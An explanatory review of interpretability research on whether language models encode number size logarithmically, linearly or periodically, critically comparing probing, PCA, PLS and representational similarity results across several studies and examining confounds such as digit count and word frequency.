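# Logarithmic, linear and periodic representations of number size in language models

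## What does it mean for a number code to be logarithmic, linear or periodic?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The network computes with vectors (lists of numbers), so a numeral such as 47 also becomes a vector. Researchers ask how the model arranges these vectors, for example whether 47 lies close to 48, whether 1,000 lies ten times as far out as 100, and whether numbers with the same last digit lie close together.

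Published studies appear to disagree about how language models represent number size. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) found numbers on a compressed, roughly logarithmic scale, similar to the one that Weber's law describes in human perception. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) concluded that the encoding is linear. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) fitted a helix, which combines a line with several circles. All three studies used open models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, which are small by current standards. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the models, but much of it comes from what the studies mean by "linear" and how they measured it.

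### From a written number to a vector

A language model receives text as tokens, which a tokenizer cuts from the text using a fixed vocabulary, and model families cut numerals differently. Qwen models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models have a single token for each number of up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). The number 100 is one token in Llama-3 and three in Qwen. In Mistral it is four, because a token for the leading space comes first, according to a table in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026). For two of Anthropic's Claude models, *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports token counts from September 2026 that are consistent with grouping digits in threes from the left, though the provider describes those counts as estimates.

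Each token then passes through a stack of layers. At every layer it has a vector, its hidden state, with 4,096 entries in Llama-3-8B and 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B. A layer adds to the hidden state that it receives. Kantamneni and Tegmark write this as

hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

where aˡ comes from attention (the part that brings in information from earlier tokens) and mˡ from a multilayer perceptron (the part that transforms each token's vector on its own).

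A language model produces a vector for each token at each layer, so researchers have to pick which one to treat as the representation of 1,234. Two studies of the same model can get different results just because they chose different vectors. Zhu and colleagues took the hidden state at the last digit of each input number. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, also used the number's last token, and averaged over five sentences that contained the number. AlQuabeh and colleagues used the vector at an equals sign, just before the model repeats the number.

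### The candidate codes

Write h(n) for the hidden state of the number n, and u, v and w for fixed directions in the space of hidden states. The formulas below leave out everything else that a token carries, such as grammar and context. Two of the candidates need only one direction:

- value code: h(n) = n·u
- logarithmic code: h(n) = log(n)·u

A power code, h(n) = n^β·u, falls between linear and logarithmic when β is between 0 and 1. β is called the Stevens exponent, after the psychologist who fitted such curves to human sensation. The code is linear at β = 1, and its spacing becomes logarithmic as β approaches 0, because (n^β − 1)/β tends to the natural logarithm of n.

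A periodic code needs two directions, since it places numbers on a circle:

- circle of period T: h(n) = cos(2πn/T)·v + sin(2πn/T)·w

A periodic feature, or Fourier feature, is a component of the code in which a number's position repeats every T integers. With T = 10, the position depends only on the number's last digit, and with T = 2, only on whether the number is even.

Because hidden states are sums, a model can hold several of these codes at once. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, for example, combines a linear term, n·u, with circles of periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A digit-wise code instead gives each digit its own circle. It resembles a set of circles with periods 10, 100 and 1,000, but from 10 to 19 the position on the period-100 circle shifts a little at each step, while the position on the tens-digit circle stays fixed until it jumps at 20.

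The table gives the straight-line distance between four pairs of numbers under each code. All directions are perpendicular and have length one. The logarithm has base 2, so doubling a number moves it a distance of 1 under the logarithmic code. On a circle with radius one and period T, two numbers that differ by d are 2·|sin(πd/T)| apart. The scale of each row is arbitrary, so distances can be compared only within a row.

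| Code | 1–2 | 10–20 | 100–101 | 100–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, n | 1 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Power, β = 0.5 | 0.41 | 1.31 | 0.05 | 4.14 |
| Logarithm, log₂ n | 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Circle, T = 10 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Circle, T = 100 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Helix, 0.1n and circle T = 10 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.63 | 10 |
| log₂ n and circle T = 10 | 1.18 | 1 | 0.62 | 1 |
| One circle per digit | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

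In the value code, 1 and 2 are as far apart as 100 and 101, because both pairs differ by one. In the logarithmic code, 1 and 2 are as far apart as 10 and 20 or 100 and 200, because each pair is a doubling, while 100 and 101 are very close together. On a circle of period 10, 10 and 20 fall on the same point. In the digit-wise code, the numbers in all four pairs are equally far apart, because exactly one digit changes by one step in each pair.

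The row that combines a logarithm with a circle is the most relevant to the disagreement in the literature. Between 100 and 101, the circle contributes 43 times as much distance as the logarithm. Between 1 and 1,000, the logarithm contributes almost 10, while the circle can contribute at most 2. Researchers studying such a model would correctly find a periodic code if they compared neighbouring large numbers, and a logarithmic one if they compared numbers across orders of magnitude.

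### Two claims that both go by "linear"

"Linear" can describe two separate properties of a number code. One is a linear readout, where some target can be recovered from the hidden state h(n) as w·h(n) + b, with fixed weights w and a constant b. The other is equal spacing, where equal differences between numbers give equal distances between hidden states.

A linear readout can recover log₂ n exactly from a logarithmic code, even though the code spaces numbers unevenly. If h(n) = log₂(n)·u, where u is a unit vector, then the weighted sum u·h(n) equals log₂ n for every n. But the step from 100 to 101 is only about a seventieth as long as the step from 1 to 2.

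Zhu and colleagues tested something close to this. They used a probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from hidden states. Their probe was a ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. In all their experiments they trained it to predict log₂ n rather than n, because their numbers ran from two digits to ten and a fit to the raw values would have been unstable. Their title is therefore a claim about readout, and a model with purely logarithmic spacing would pass their test. Cacioli describes their result as favouring linear over logarithmic targets, which does not match the equation in Zhu and colleagues' paper.

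The choice of target also determines the kind of error a probe makes. An error of 0.0144 in log₂ n corresponds to a 1% error in n, which is 1 when n is 100 and 100,000 when n is ten million, so a probe can predict the logarithm very well and still be useless for recovering exact values.

Even a perfect linear readout of n itself would not establish equal spacing. Take a hidden state with log₂ n along one direction and 0.0001·n along another. Multiplying the second coordinate by 10,000 gives n exactly. For numbers up to 1,000, though, the second coordinate never exceeds 0.1, so the distances are logarithmic for practical purposes. (A real hidden state also contains noise, and a direction this faint would probably drown in it.)

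The reverse inference, from distances to a weighted sum, is safer. If the distance between hidden states grows in proportion to the difference between their numbers, the states must lie on a straight line, and a weighted sum then recovers n. But equal differences can give equal distances even when distance does not grow in proportion to the difference. On each of the circles and on the helix in the table, 1 and 2 are as far apart as 100 and 101. A circle alone is not enough to recover the size of a number.

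Periodic codes also allow linear readouts, but of a different target, such as the last digit of n. Suppose a classifier gives each possible last digit r the score cos(2πr/10)·c + sin(2πr/10)·s, where c and s are the two coordinates of n on the circle of period 10. The score equals cos(2π(n − r)/10), which is highest when r is the last digit of n, so ten weighted sums are enough to read the digit off. With the right target, linear decoding can therefore work on every code in the table.

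The wider literature has the same ambiguity. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the idea that networks represent features as directions, and distinguish a version about measurement (a linear probe can measure the concept) from one about intervention (adding a vector changes it). They argue that such claims are well-defined only relative to a particular model, a place in it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. One of their examples is a small network that other researchers trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black against white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. A linear probe for n could likewise do poorly if the model represents log n. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also treats linear representation and linear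 accessibility as distinct assumptions.

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) uses "linear" in a looser sense. It calls number codes of the form v·f(n) linear, even if f is nonlinear, because all the representations lie along the single direction v. The logarithmic code is linear in this sense.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear classifiers can read a quantity accurately from a model's hidden states even when those states lie along a curve. The quantity was the mean of a normal distribution rather than the size of a single number. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B long series of integers drawn from the distribution, and its hidden states traced a curve as the mean went from 300 to 700. Linear classifiers identified the mean with accuracy between 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. A classifier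 for one pair of neighbouring means worked only for nearby means, as one would expect on a curve.

### What the instruments can and cannot reveal

Linear probes date from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and remain the most common tool. A probe must succeed on numbers outside its training set to show that the hidden states contain the information. Cacioli trained a probe on 26 numbers with hidden states of 4,096 dimensions, and it fitted perfectly at every layer, as it would have fitted almost any 26 targets. He therefore did not use the quality of the fit to choose layers. Zhu and colleagues avoided the problem by using thousands of numbers and a separate test set.

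A successful probe is also little help in finding out what else the model represents. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) surveyed arithmetic quantities in three models, and its probes could decode 89% of 1,620 candidate cases. The directions for different quantities overlapped heavily, partly because the quantities are functions of the same digits, and the paper warns against taking probe accuracy as evidence of structure specific to one concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, points out that a model may also hold information it never uses. Researchers test for use with activation patching, in which they replace part of a hidden state while the model runs and check whether the output changes.

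Principal component analysis (PCA) works without being told the values of the numbers. It finds the direction along which the hidden states vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. If the first component turns out to follow log n, nobody has steered it there. AlQuabeh and colleagues prefer PCA for this reason, and because it keeps the relative spacing of the points. I̶n̶

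 this last respect their argument needs a condition, namely that the hidden states lie close to a straight line. If the line of numbers bends, projecting it onto one axis shortens the steps wherever it turns away from that axis. Evenly spaced points on a quarter-circle, for instance, look about 30% closer together at the ends than in the middle. PCA also ranks directions by size alone. The largest variation may reflect the number of tokens or digits, and a faint direction that carries n precisely will not appear among the first components.

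Partial least squares (PLS) is a supervised method that finds the direction whose projection has the greatest covariance with a target chosen by the researcher. It therefore favours directions that have high variance and are related to the target, which helps it pick out a number line among other sources of variation. It is less reliable for measuring the spacing along that line, because when the target is n, PLS favours directions that make the projection resemble n. AlQuabeh and colleagues used both principal component analysis (PCA) and PLS, and found weaker compression with PLS, which they attribute to this distortion.

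In representational similarity analysis (RSA), the researcher measures the distance between every pair of items, arranges the distances in a matrix, and correlates it with the matrix that a theory predicts. This does not require choosing a direction. The method comes from neuroscience, and *Representational geometry* explains that it is appealing there because it can compare a brain region with a computer model without matching individual units. Cacioli used 26 numbers, which give 325 pairs. He compared their distances with |m − n| for a value code, |log m − log n| for a logarithmic one and |m^β − n^β| for a power code, using rank correlation. Since each number takes part in 25 pairs, the 325 distances are not independent, and an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence. He therefore used the Mantel test, which shuffles the labels of the numbers many times (here 10,000) and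 counts how often the shuffled labels give a correlation at least as high as the real ones.

RSA can show that distances shrink in the way a logarithm predicts, but not that the code is specifically logarithmic. As Cacioli acknowledges, any smooth, monotonic compression would give similar correlations. RSA also adds up differences across all directions, so the largest ones dominate. For example, the table's combined code of log₂ n and a circle would give a strongly logarithmic result for numbers between 1 and 1,000, even with the circle fully intact.

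Researchers usually look for periodic codes with the Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the hidden states vary at each period as n increases. A peak at T = 10 does not prove that the last digit can be recovered from the hidden states. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proved that some power at period T or its harmonics is necessary for a linear probe to classify the remainder of n after division by T better than chance, but that no amount of power guarantees more than near-chance performance. A small example in the style of their proof is a code that stores only the sum of the two digits of a number below 100. This sum rises and falls with period 10, which produces a clear peak, but 3, 12, 21 and 30 all share one hidden state, so no probe, linear or not, can recover their last digits from it.

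### Why the tested range matters

A logarithm is steep at first and then flattens, but a short enough stretch of any smooth curve looks straight. How well a straight line fits log n therefore depends on which numbers a researcher tests.

If n is uniformly distributed between almost 0 and some maximum N, a straight line accounts for 75% of the variance of log n. This result doesn't depend on N, because dividing n by N only shifts the logarithm by a constant. The variable x = n/N is uniform between 0 and 1. Its variance is 1/12, the variance of ln x is 1, and their covariance is 1/4, so the squared correlation is (1/4)² divided by 1/12, or 0.75. For the integers from 1 to 1,000, a straight line accounts for 76% of the variance. This rises to 93% over a tenfold range, such as 10 to 100, and to above 99.9% between 1,000 and 1,100, where no realistic experiment could distinguish a linear code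 from a logarithmic one.

These figures apply equally to a probe for n in a model that represents only log n. Over the integers up to 1,000, the probe would reach an R² (the share of variance that a fit accounts for) of 0.76, which many readers would take as good evidence for a value code. R² depends on the spacing of the test numbers as well as their range. If the researcher spaces them evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000, with as many between 1 and 10 as between 100 and 1,000, R² falls to 0.62.

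AlQuabeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found linear codes because they used narrow ranges of numbers. This is plausible but does not fit every case. When Kantamneni and Tegmark applied PCA to an early layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the first component for 0 to 99 was close to a straight line. A purely logarithmic direction would bend visibly over that range, because a line accounts for only about 80% of the variance of log n there. When they extended the range to 360, the first component broke sharply at 100, where the third digit appears, although neither n nor log n has a jump there.

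## Are numbers spaced logarithmically inside language models?

Two research projects have measured the spacing of numbers directly. AlQuabeh and colleagues projected hidden states onto a line and compared the gaps between numbers of different sizes, while Cacioli compared the distances between all pairs of 26 numbers. Both found that large numbers lie much closer together than they would if all numbers were equally spaced. Neither experiment can distinguish a logarithm from other curves that flatten in a similar way. All the models tested had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

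### Gaps between powers of ten

AlQuabeh and colleagues gave six open models prompts of the form "x=", preceded by some completed examples, so that the model would repeat x. They recorded the hidden state at the equals sign. The values of x came in groups, each around a power of ten, so the numbers in each group were about ten times as large as those in the group before.

They then applied PCA and kept only the first component, which gives each number a position on a line. A rank correlation, ρ, measures whether the positions follow the order of the numbers. The scaling rate index, β, measures how the gaps between neighbouring groups change along the line, treating each gap as β times the one before.

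Suppose the groups around 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 have average positions of 0, 4, 6 and 7. The gaps are 4, 2 and 1, so β is 0.5. A logarithmic code might put the same groups at 0, 4, 8 and 12, where all the gaps are equal and β is 1. A linear code with the same first gap would put them at 0, 4, 44 and 444. Each gap would be ten times the previous one, so β would be 10.

In a power code, where position grows as n^b, the Stevens exponent b is the base-10 logarithm of the scaling rate index. The gap between 10^k and 10^(k+1) is 10^(bk)·(10^b − 1), so each gap is 10^b times the previous one. Readers can therefore compare AlQuabeh and colleagues' values with Cacioli's, although the two papers use β for different quantities.

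With PCA, the index ranged from 0.54 to 1.33 across the six models. It was below 1 in Llama-2-7B, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-2 Large, and close to 1 in Mistral-7B. Even 1.33 corresponds to a Stevens exponent of only 0.12, while equal spacing requires an exponent of 1. It therefore seems too strong to describe the models with higher values as approaching linear spacing, as AlQuabeh and colleagues do.

The low values are not logarithmic either. If each gap is 0.54 times the one before, the gaps never add up to more than 2.2 times the first gap, however many powers of ten follow, whereas a logarithm grows without limit. Both curves are strongly compressed over a few powers of ten, but a model with an index of 0.54 would space very large numbers much more closely than a logarithmic one.

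The rank correlation was above 0.9 in five of the six models. In Llama-3.1-8B it was only 0.41, so the numbers were not in order along the first component, and an index calculated from the gaps between them is a poor measure of number spacing. In a second experiment, on birth years and populations, AlQuabeh and colleagues themselves disregard β if the order is poor.

For each model, they report the index only at the layer where the first component explains the most variance. This is sensible because PCA distorts the spacing least when the points lie close to a line, but they warn that other layers with similar explained variance need checking too. Varying the number of samples or the number of examples in the prompt changed the results less for numbers than for the control letter strings.

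Some of the variation in β could also come from the position of the hidden state. At the equals sign, the model is about to write the first token of its answer. This token is the first digit in models that write numbers digit by digit, but it can contain up to three digits in Llama-3.1-8B, so the hidden state has to prepare different outputs in different models.

AlQuabeh and colleagues posted the paper in February 2025, and its preprint record listed no later version as of January 2026. Two of them later contributed to a broader study by Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*. It applied PCA to nine base models (models without later instruction training) using integers from 0 to 10,000. Compression again differed between models, and was weaker in those whose training text contained relatively more large integers. If the spacing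 varies with the training data, there is no reason to expect it to be exactly logarithmic in every model.

### Why partial least squares gives a different spacing

AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the analysis with PLS, which uses the numbers' values to choose the direction. The index rose to 2.00 in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.62 in Llama-2-7B. In Mistral-7B it was 14.87, with a standard deviation of 8.28. The table shows the Stevens exponent corresponding to each index and the gaps it implies when the first gap is 1.

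| Scaling rate index | First three gaps | Stevens exponent | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 1, 0.54, 0.29 | −0.27 | Lowest value with PCA |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | Logarithmic code |
| 1.33 | 1, 1.33, 1.77 | 0.12 | Highest value with PCA |
| 2.00 | 1, 2, 4 | 0.30 | Llama-3.1-8B with PLS |
| 2.62 | 1, 2.62, 6.86 | 0.42 | Llama-2-7B with PLS |
| 10 | 1, 10, 100 | 1 | Equal spacing |
| 14.87 | 1, 14.87, 221 | 1.17 | Mistral-7B with PLS |

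Taken literally, the Mistral value would mean that large numbers are further apart than they would be with equal spacing. With PCA, the same model's spacing was close to logarithmic.

Much of the discrepancy comes from how PLS is calculated. Let x be a number's hidden state and y its target value, with the average subtracted from both. The first PLS direction is proportional to the sum of y·x over all the numbers, so each hidden state is weighted by how far the number's value is from the average. For equally sized groups at 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the average is 2,777.5 and the deviations are −2,767.5, −2,677.5, −1,777.5 and 7,222.5, so the first direction mainly separates the group at 10,000 from the other three.

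PLS can create a number line where none exists. Suppose a model gives each of the four groups its own perpendicular direction, so that all the groups are equally far from each other. Each group's projection onto the PLS direction is then exactly proportional to the deviation of its target from the mean. PLS would place the four groups at 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, apart from a shift and a change of scale, and the index would be 10. If the researcher used the logarithms of the numbers as the target instead, the same hidden states would give an index of 1. PCA would find no preferred direction in them.

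Real hidden states are less extreme than this because they have some ordered structure. But a model has thousands of dimensions, and PLS can combine any that happen to separate large numbers from small ones, which stretches the upper end of the line. This probably also explains the instability in Mistral. When the direction mostly separates the group of the largest numbers from the rest, the other groups land close together, and a slight change in one of the gaps between them can change the ratio greatly.

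AlQuabeh and colleagues' preference for PCA is reasonable for the models in which it finds an ordered line. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, PLS reached a rank correlation of 0.93 where PCA reached 0.41. That model's hidden states contained the order of the numbers, but the first principal component did not capture it. PLS did find a line, but its spacing is hard to trust.

### Distances between 26 numbers

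Cacioli compared distances in the whole hidden state, so he did not have to choose a direction. He registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. His main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and he used the numbers 1 to 10, 15, the tens from 20 to 90, and 100, 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000.

He averaged each number's hidden states over five simple sentences and measured the distance between every pair of numbers in two ways. One was the ordinary straight-line distance, and the other was cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. He then fitted three equations to the distances d between numbers m and n:

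- linear: d = a + b·|m − n|
- logarithmic: d = a + b·|log m − log n|
- power: d = a + b·|m^β − n^β|

Here a and b are constants he estimated from the data, and β is the Stevens exponent. He compared the equations using R² and the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters. He also used RSA, which compares only the rank order of the distances. The planned test covered the upper 16 layers of each model.

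The logarithmic equation fit better than the linear one at all 16 layers, in both models and with both kinds of distance. With cosine distance, at Llama's peak layers, logarithmic distance explained 83–88% of the variance and linear distance explained 14–32%, with rank correlations of 0.93–0.96 and 0.51–0.69 respectively. The base version of Llama gave almost the same results as the instruct version, so the compression does not come from instruction training.

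Cacioli added Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after registering the study. The logarithm again fitted best at all 14 upper layers, but the fit was weaker. Excluding the final layer, where he suspects the higher values are artefacts, the rank correlation reached 0.79 and R² reached 0.54, which leaves almost half of the variation in distance unexplained. He suggests that Qwen's slightly smaller hidden state could be responsible, but this seems doubtful because it still has 3,584 entries for 26 numbers. Tokenization doesn't seem to explain the weaker fit either. Qwen splits numbers into digits, so the last token of every multiple of ten is a zero, but Mistral does the same and fits the logarithm better.

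Cacioli gives 0.68 as the lowest rank correlation across both main models and all the quantities he tested, but elsewhere in the paper he gives it as the lowest R². He again treats it as a correlation in his follow-up, *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026). If 0.68 is a correlation, R² in the weakest cases could be nearer 0.46, the square of 0.68.

The follow-up also helps to rule out a possible artefact. If the hidden states of small numbers varied much more from sentence to sentence than those of large numbers, their averages would be noisier, and small numbers would look further apart than they are. Cacioli found that the variation does fall as numbers grow, but the exponents he fitted for the full hidden state imply a drop of only 19–27% between 1 and 1,000. Under a logarithmic code, the gap between consecutive integers shrinks several hundredfold over this range.

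The Stevens exponent was about 0.01 for numbers in Llama, Mistral and Qwen, which corresponds to a scaling rate index of 1.02. Cacioli interprets this as practically pure logarithmic compression. Such close agreement could also come from the fitting procedure. If the search allowed only positive exponents, it would stop near zero for any representation at least as compressed as a logarithm. It would then give the same result for a model with an exponent of −0.27, the equivalent of AlQuabeh and colleagues' lowest value. Cacioli doesn't state the limits of the search, so this is only a possibility.

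Cacioli's result for Llama-3-8B also seems to conflict with that of AlQuabeh and colleagues, who did not find an ordered first component in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. When Cacioli applied PCA to the 26 averages as a check on his analysis, the first component correlated with log n at more than 0.8. The experiments differed in the token, prompt, numbers and model version. Nobody has varied these one at a time, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear.

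The study also covered 19 durations, from one second to one year, and 14 lengths, from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. The logarithmic equation again fit better than the linear one at all 16 layers, although the power equation fit durations best of the three at 9 layers in Llama and 4 in Mistral. These results are weaker evidence about size because the expressions used mixed units and Cacioli took the hidden state at the last token, which in "5 minutes" belongs to the unit. Seconds, minutes, hours and days are in order of size, so differences between the unit words could produce part of the pattern. In his own check, different amounts in the same unit had more similar representations than equal amounts in different units.

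### Other codes that would pass the same test

Fitting better than a linear code is weak evidence for a logarithmic code when the numbers run from 1 to 1,000. A linear code would put 1 and 100 closer together than 500 and 700, and almost any compressed code will fit better than that. Cacioli tested the power equation but no other compressed alternatives, such as splines or piecewise-linear curves.

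Even a piecewise linear code can resemble a logarithm on the 26 numbers he chose. Suppose a code gives the ranges 1–10, 10–100 and 100–1,000 the same length and spaces numbers evenly within each range. It puts 10, 20 and 30 at equal intervals, but above 100 the same interval covers a difference of 100 instead of 10. On his 26 numbers, log n accounts for about 99% of the variance of this code. In real hidden states, the logarithm explained at most 88% of the variance in distances, so distinguishing the two codes there would require a test designed for it.

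The constant a in his equations also allows any two different numbers to be some fixed distance apart, whatever their sizes. If d were 10 + 0.1·|log₂ m − log₂ n|, the logarithmic equation would have an R² of 1, yet 1 and 1,000 would be only 9% further apart than 1 and 2. Most of each distance would come from the numbers being different at all, and very little from their sizes. RSA has the same limitation, because adding a constant to every distance does not change their order. A high R² therefore shows that size predicts the variation in distance well, but not how large this variation is.

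His choice of numbers also makes periodic codes hard to detect. Every number from 20 upwards is a multiple of 10, so a feature of period 2, 5 or 10 has the same value for all of them. Including 10 itself, this applies to 16 of the 26 numbers and 120 of the 325 pairs. Such features add no distance within those pairs, however strong they are in the model. The six multiples of 100 also coincide on a circle of period 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix has periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

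Such features could still affect pairs that include 15 or a number from 1 to 9. But several of those pairs are far apart in size. If numbers are placed by their base-2 logarithms, adding a circle of radius one and period 10 raises the distance between 1 and 1,000 only from 9.97 to 9.98.

Cacioli planned to test for periodicity by looking for regular patterns in what the three equations left unexplained, but only if R² fell below 0.20 in most of the upper layers for some model and quantity. No model and quantity met this condition, and he concluded that there was no evidence of a remaining periodic code. Because he never ran the test, this lack of evidence does not count as evidence against one. A strong periodic component can exist even when the logarithmic trend fits well. His numbers would also have suited the test poorly, because they include consecutive integers only from 1 to 10.

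The study is a single-author preprint. Its advance registration and public code count in its favour, and Cacioli reports several hypotheses that failed. He also lists the planned checks he left out. One would have repeated the measurements with number words such as "forty-seven" to help separate a number's size from its written form. His digit-count and noun controls address the same problem in other ways.

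### Narrower ranges

In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, the same author compared distances over much narrower ranges, using all the integers from 4 to 20 in one test and 13 values between 70 and 130 in another. The table shows the highest rank correlation between logarithmic distance and cosine distance at the upper layers, for three models that he had also tested on numbers from 1 to 1,000. The first Qwen value leaves out the final layer.

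| Model | 1 to 1,000 | 4 to 20 | 70 to 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.24 |

Three further models reached between 0.60 and 0.89 from 4 to 20, and between 0.14 and 0.26 from 70 to 130.

The results for the integers from 4 to 20 show that the good fit does not depend on round numbers, at least when the numbers are small. They are less useful for deciding between logarithmic and equal spacing, because a straight line accounts for 96% of the variance of log n over this range.

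Between 70 and 130, a straight line accounts for about 99% of the variation in the logarithm, so a logarithmic code and a value code predict nearly the same distances. The low correlations are therefore evidence against both as full descriptions of the hidden states. The size of a number explains much of the distance between 3 and 300, but much less of the distance between 85 and 115. The hidden states around 100 do not form the smooth, nearly even line that the result for 1 to 1,000 would suggest.

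One visible irregularity is at 100, where numbers gain a third digit. When *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* added a fixed jump there to the logarithmic distances, the best correlations for the six models rose to between 0.32 and 0.68.

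## Is the compression about size, or about how numbers are written?

The jump at 100 suggests another explanation for the compression. Larger numbers are longer strings and occur less often in text, and both length and frequency change roughly with the logarithm of n. A model that encoded only one of these surface features could appear to space numbers logarithmically. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) argues that models represent numbers digit by digit. Longer numbers fill more positions in such a code, so distances would also grow with differences in length.

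### Length and frequency both follow the logarithm

A whole number n has ⌊log₁₀ n⌋ + 1 digits, where the brackets mean rounding down. The digit count is the same for 200 and 900, but over several powers of ten it rises roughly linearly with log n.

A model that represented only digit count would pass the test for logarithmic compression that AlQuabeh and colleagues used. Their groups of numbers included 1–20, 81–120 and 981–1,020, which have 1.55, 2.53 and 3.53 digits on average. Because the average rises by about one digit from each group to the next, the model would have a scaling rate index of almost exactly 1, the logarithmic value. Over these three groups and the one around 10,000, the rank correlation between its representation and n would be about 0.97, the same as the highest value they found.

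Cacioli's test is harder to pass. If the distance between two hidden states were simply the difference in digit count, the logarithmic equation would still fit better than the linear one, explaining 64% of the variance over his 325 pairs compared with 36%. But if distances depended only on the two digit counts, the logarithmic equation could not explain more than about 67%, however the model arranged the four lengths. It explained 83–88% at Llama's peak layers, so Llama must also distinguish numbers of the same length in a way that follows their size. In Qwen it explained at most 54%, leaving out the final layer, so the fit alone does not rule out that Qwen represents only digit count.

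Frequency is harder to separate from size. Suppose a number's frequency in text follows a power law, f(n) = C·n^(−α). Then

log f(n) = log C − α·log n

and the difference in log frequency between m and n is α·|log m − log n|. This is the logarithmic distance multiplied by a constant. The fitted slope in Cacioli's equation absorbs the constant, and rank correlation ignores it. If the power law held exactly, every measure of fit would be the same for size and frequency, however many numbers a researcher tested. Cacioli's count of integers in web text does follow a power law approximately, though real frequencies have irregularities, such as the extra popularity of round numbers, that a researcher could use to separate the two.

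### Letter strings as a control

AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated their experiment with random letter strings whose lengths matched the token lengths of the numbers. Letter strings have no numerical size, so any order along the first principal component must come from length or something related to it. The table compares numbers and letter strings, each at the layer where its explained variance is highest.

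| Model | Rank correlation: numbers, letters | Scaling rate index: numbers, letters | Variance explained: numbers, letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97, 0.45 | 0.83, 1.21 | 60%, 24% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94, 0.89 | 0.54, 0.53 | 31%, 16% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95, 0.11 | 0.58, 0.80 | 32%, 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96, 0.89 | 1.05, 0.60 | 44%, 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41, 0.56 | 1.14, 0.16 | 48%, 19% |
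| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93, 0.57 | 1.33, 0.47 | 35%, 17% |

In Pythia, the letter strings were almost as well ordered as the numbers and had nearly the same scaling rate index. A code for string length could produce both results. Letters were also well ordered in Mistral, but more strongly compressed than numbers. The control gives the clearest evidence for a representation of size in Llama-2 and GPT-2 Large, where numbers formed an ordered line and letters did not. But the comparison uses different layers (layer 18 for numbers and layer 5 for letters in GPT-2 Large), and letters might be better ordered in other layers.

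AlQuabeh and colleagues put more weight on the variance explained, which was higher for numbers than for random letters in every model. They conclude that numbers align along a line in a way that random letters do not. But numbers in the same group are also written similarly. All the numbers from 9,981 to 10,020 begin with 99 or 100, whereas random five-letter strings share little except their length. This similarity should make the hidden states within a number group more alike, regardless of how the model represents size, and so leave more of the total variance between groups. Letter strings with shared opening letters would have been a fairer comparison.

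### Digit count, tokens and word frequency

Cacioli used a variance partition, with log size and digit count in one regression, to measure the contribution of each. Log size explained 55–63% of the variance that digit count left unexplained (its partial R²), and digit count explained 8–15% of what log size left unexplained. Elsewhere he describes the same figures as shares of the total variance, which would make size look far more dominant than it is.

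The two predictors overlap heavily. Over his 325 pairs, the difference in digit count correlates at 0.80 with the difference in log size. In a layer where log size alone explains 85% of the variance in distance and digit count has a partial R² of 10%, digit count alone would explain about 66%, and both together about 86.5%. Adding log size to digit count would gain about 20 percentage points, while adding digit count to log size would gain 1.5. The regression could not assign the remaining 65 or so points of explained variance to either predictor.

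This still favours size, since digit count adds little once size is in the regression, while the reverse is not true. But the partition did not include frequency, so the 20 points that Cacioli attributes to size could equally be due to frequency, which also varies among numbers of the same length.

He also checked whether the number of tokens explained the compression. In Llama-3, 25 of his 26 numbers are single tokens, and his single-token check changed R² by only 0.006. Token count is therefore an unlikely explanation in Llama, but digit count could still be one. The model receives 300 as one token rather than three characters, but it could learn from the contexts in which such tokens occur that 300 belongs with the other three-digit numbers.

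To test the role of frequency, Cacioli chose 26 nouns whose probabilities in the model matched those of the numbers (rank correlation 0.89). If models generally arranged words by frequency, the distances between these nouns should also have reflected their differences in frequency. The distances correlated with differences in frequency rank at only 0.04–0.17, and with differences in meaning at 0.41–0.66.

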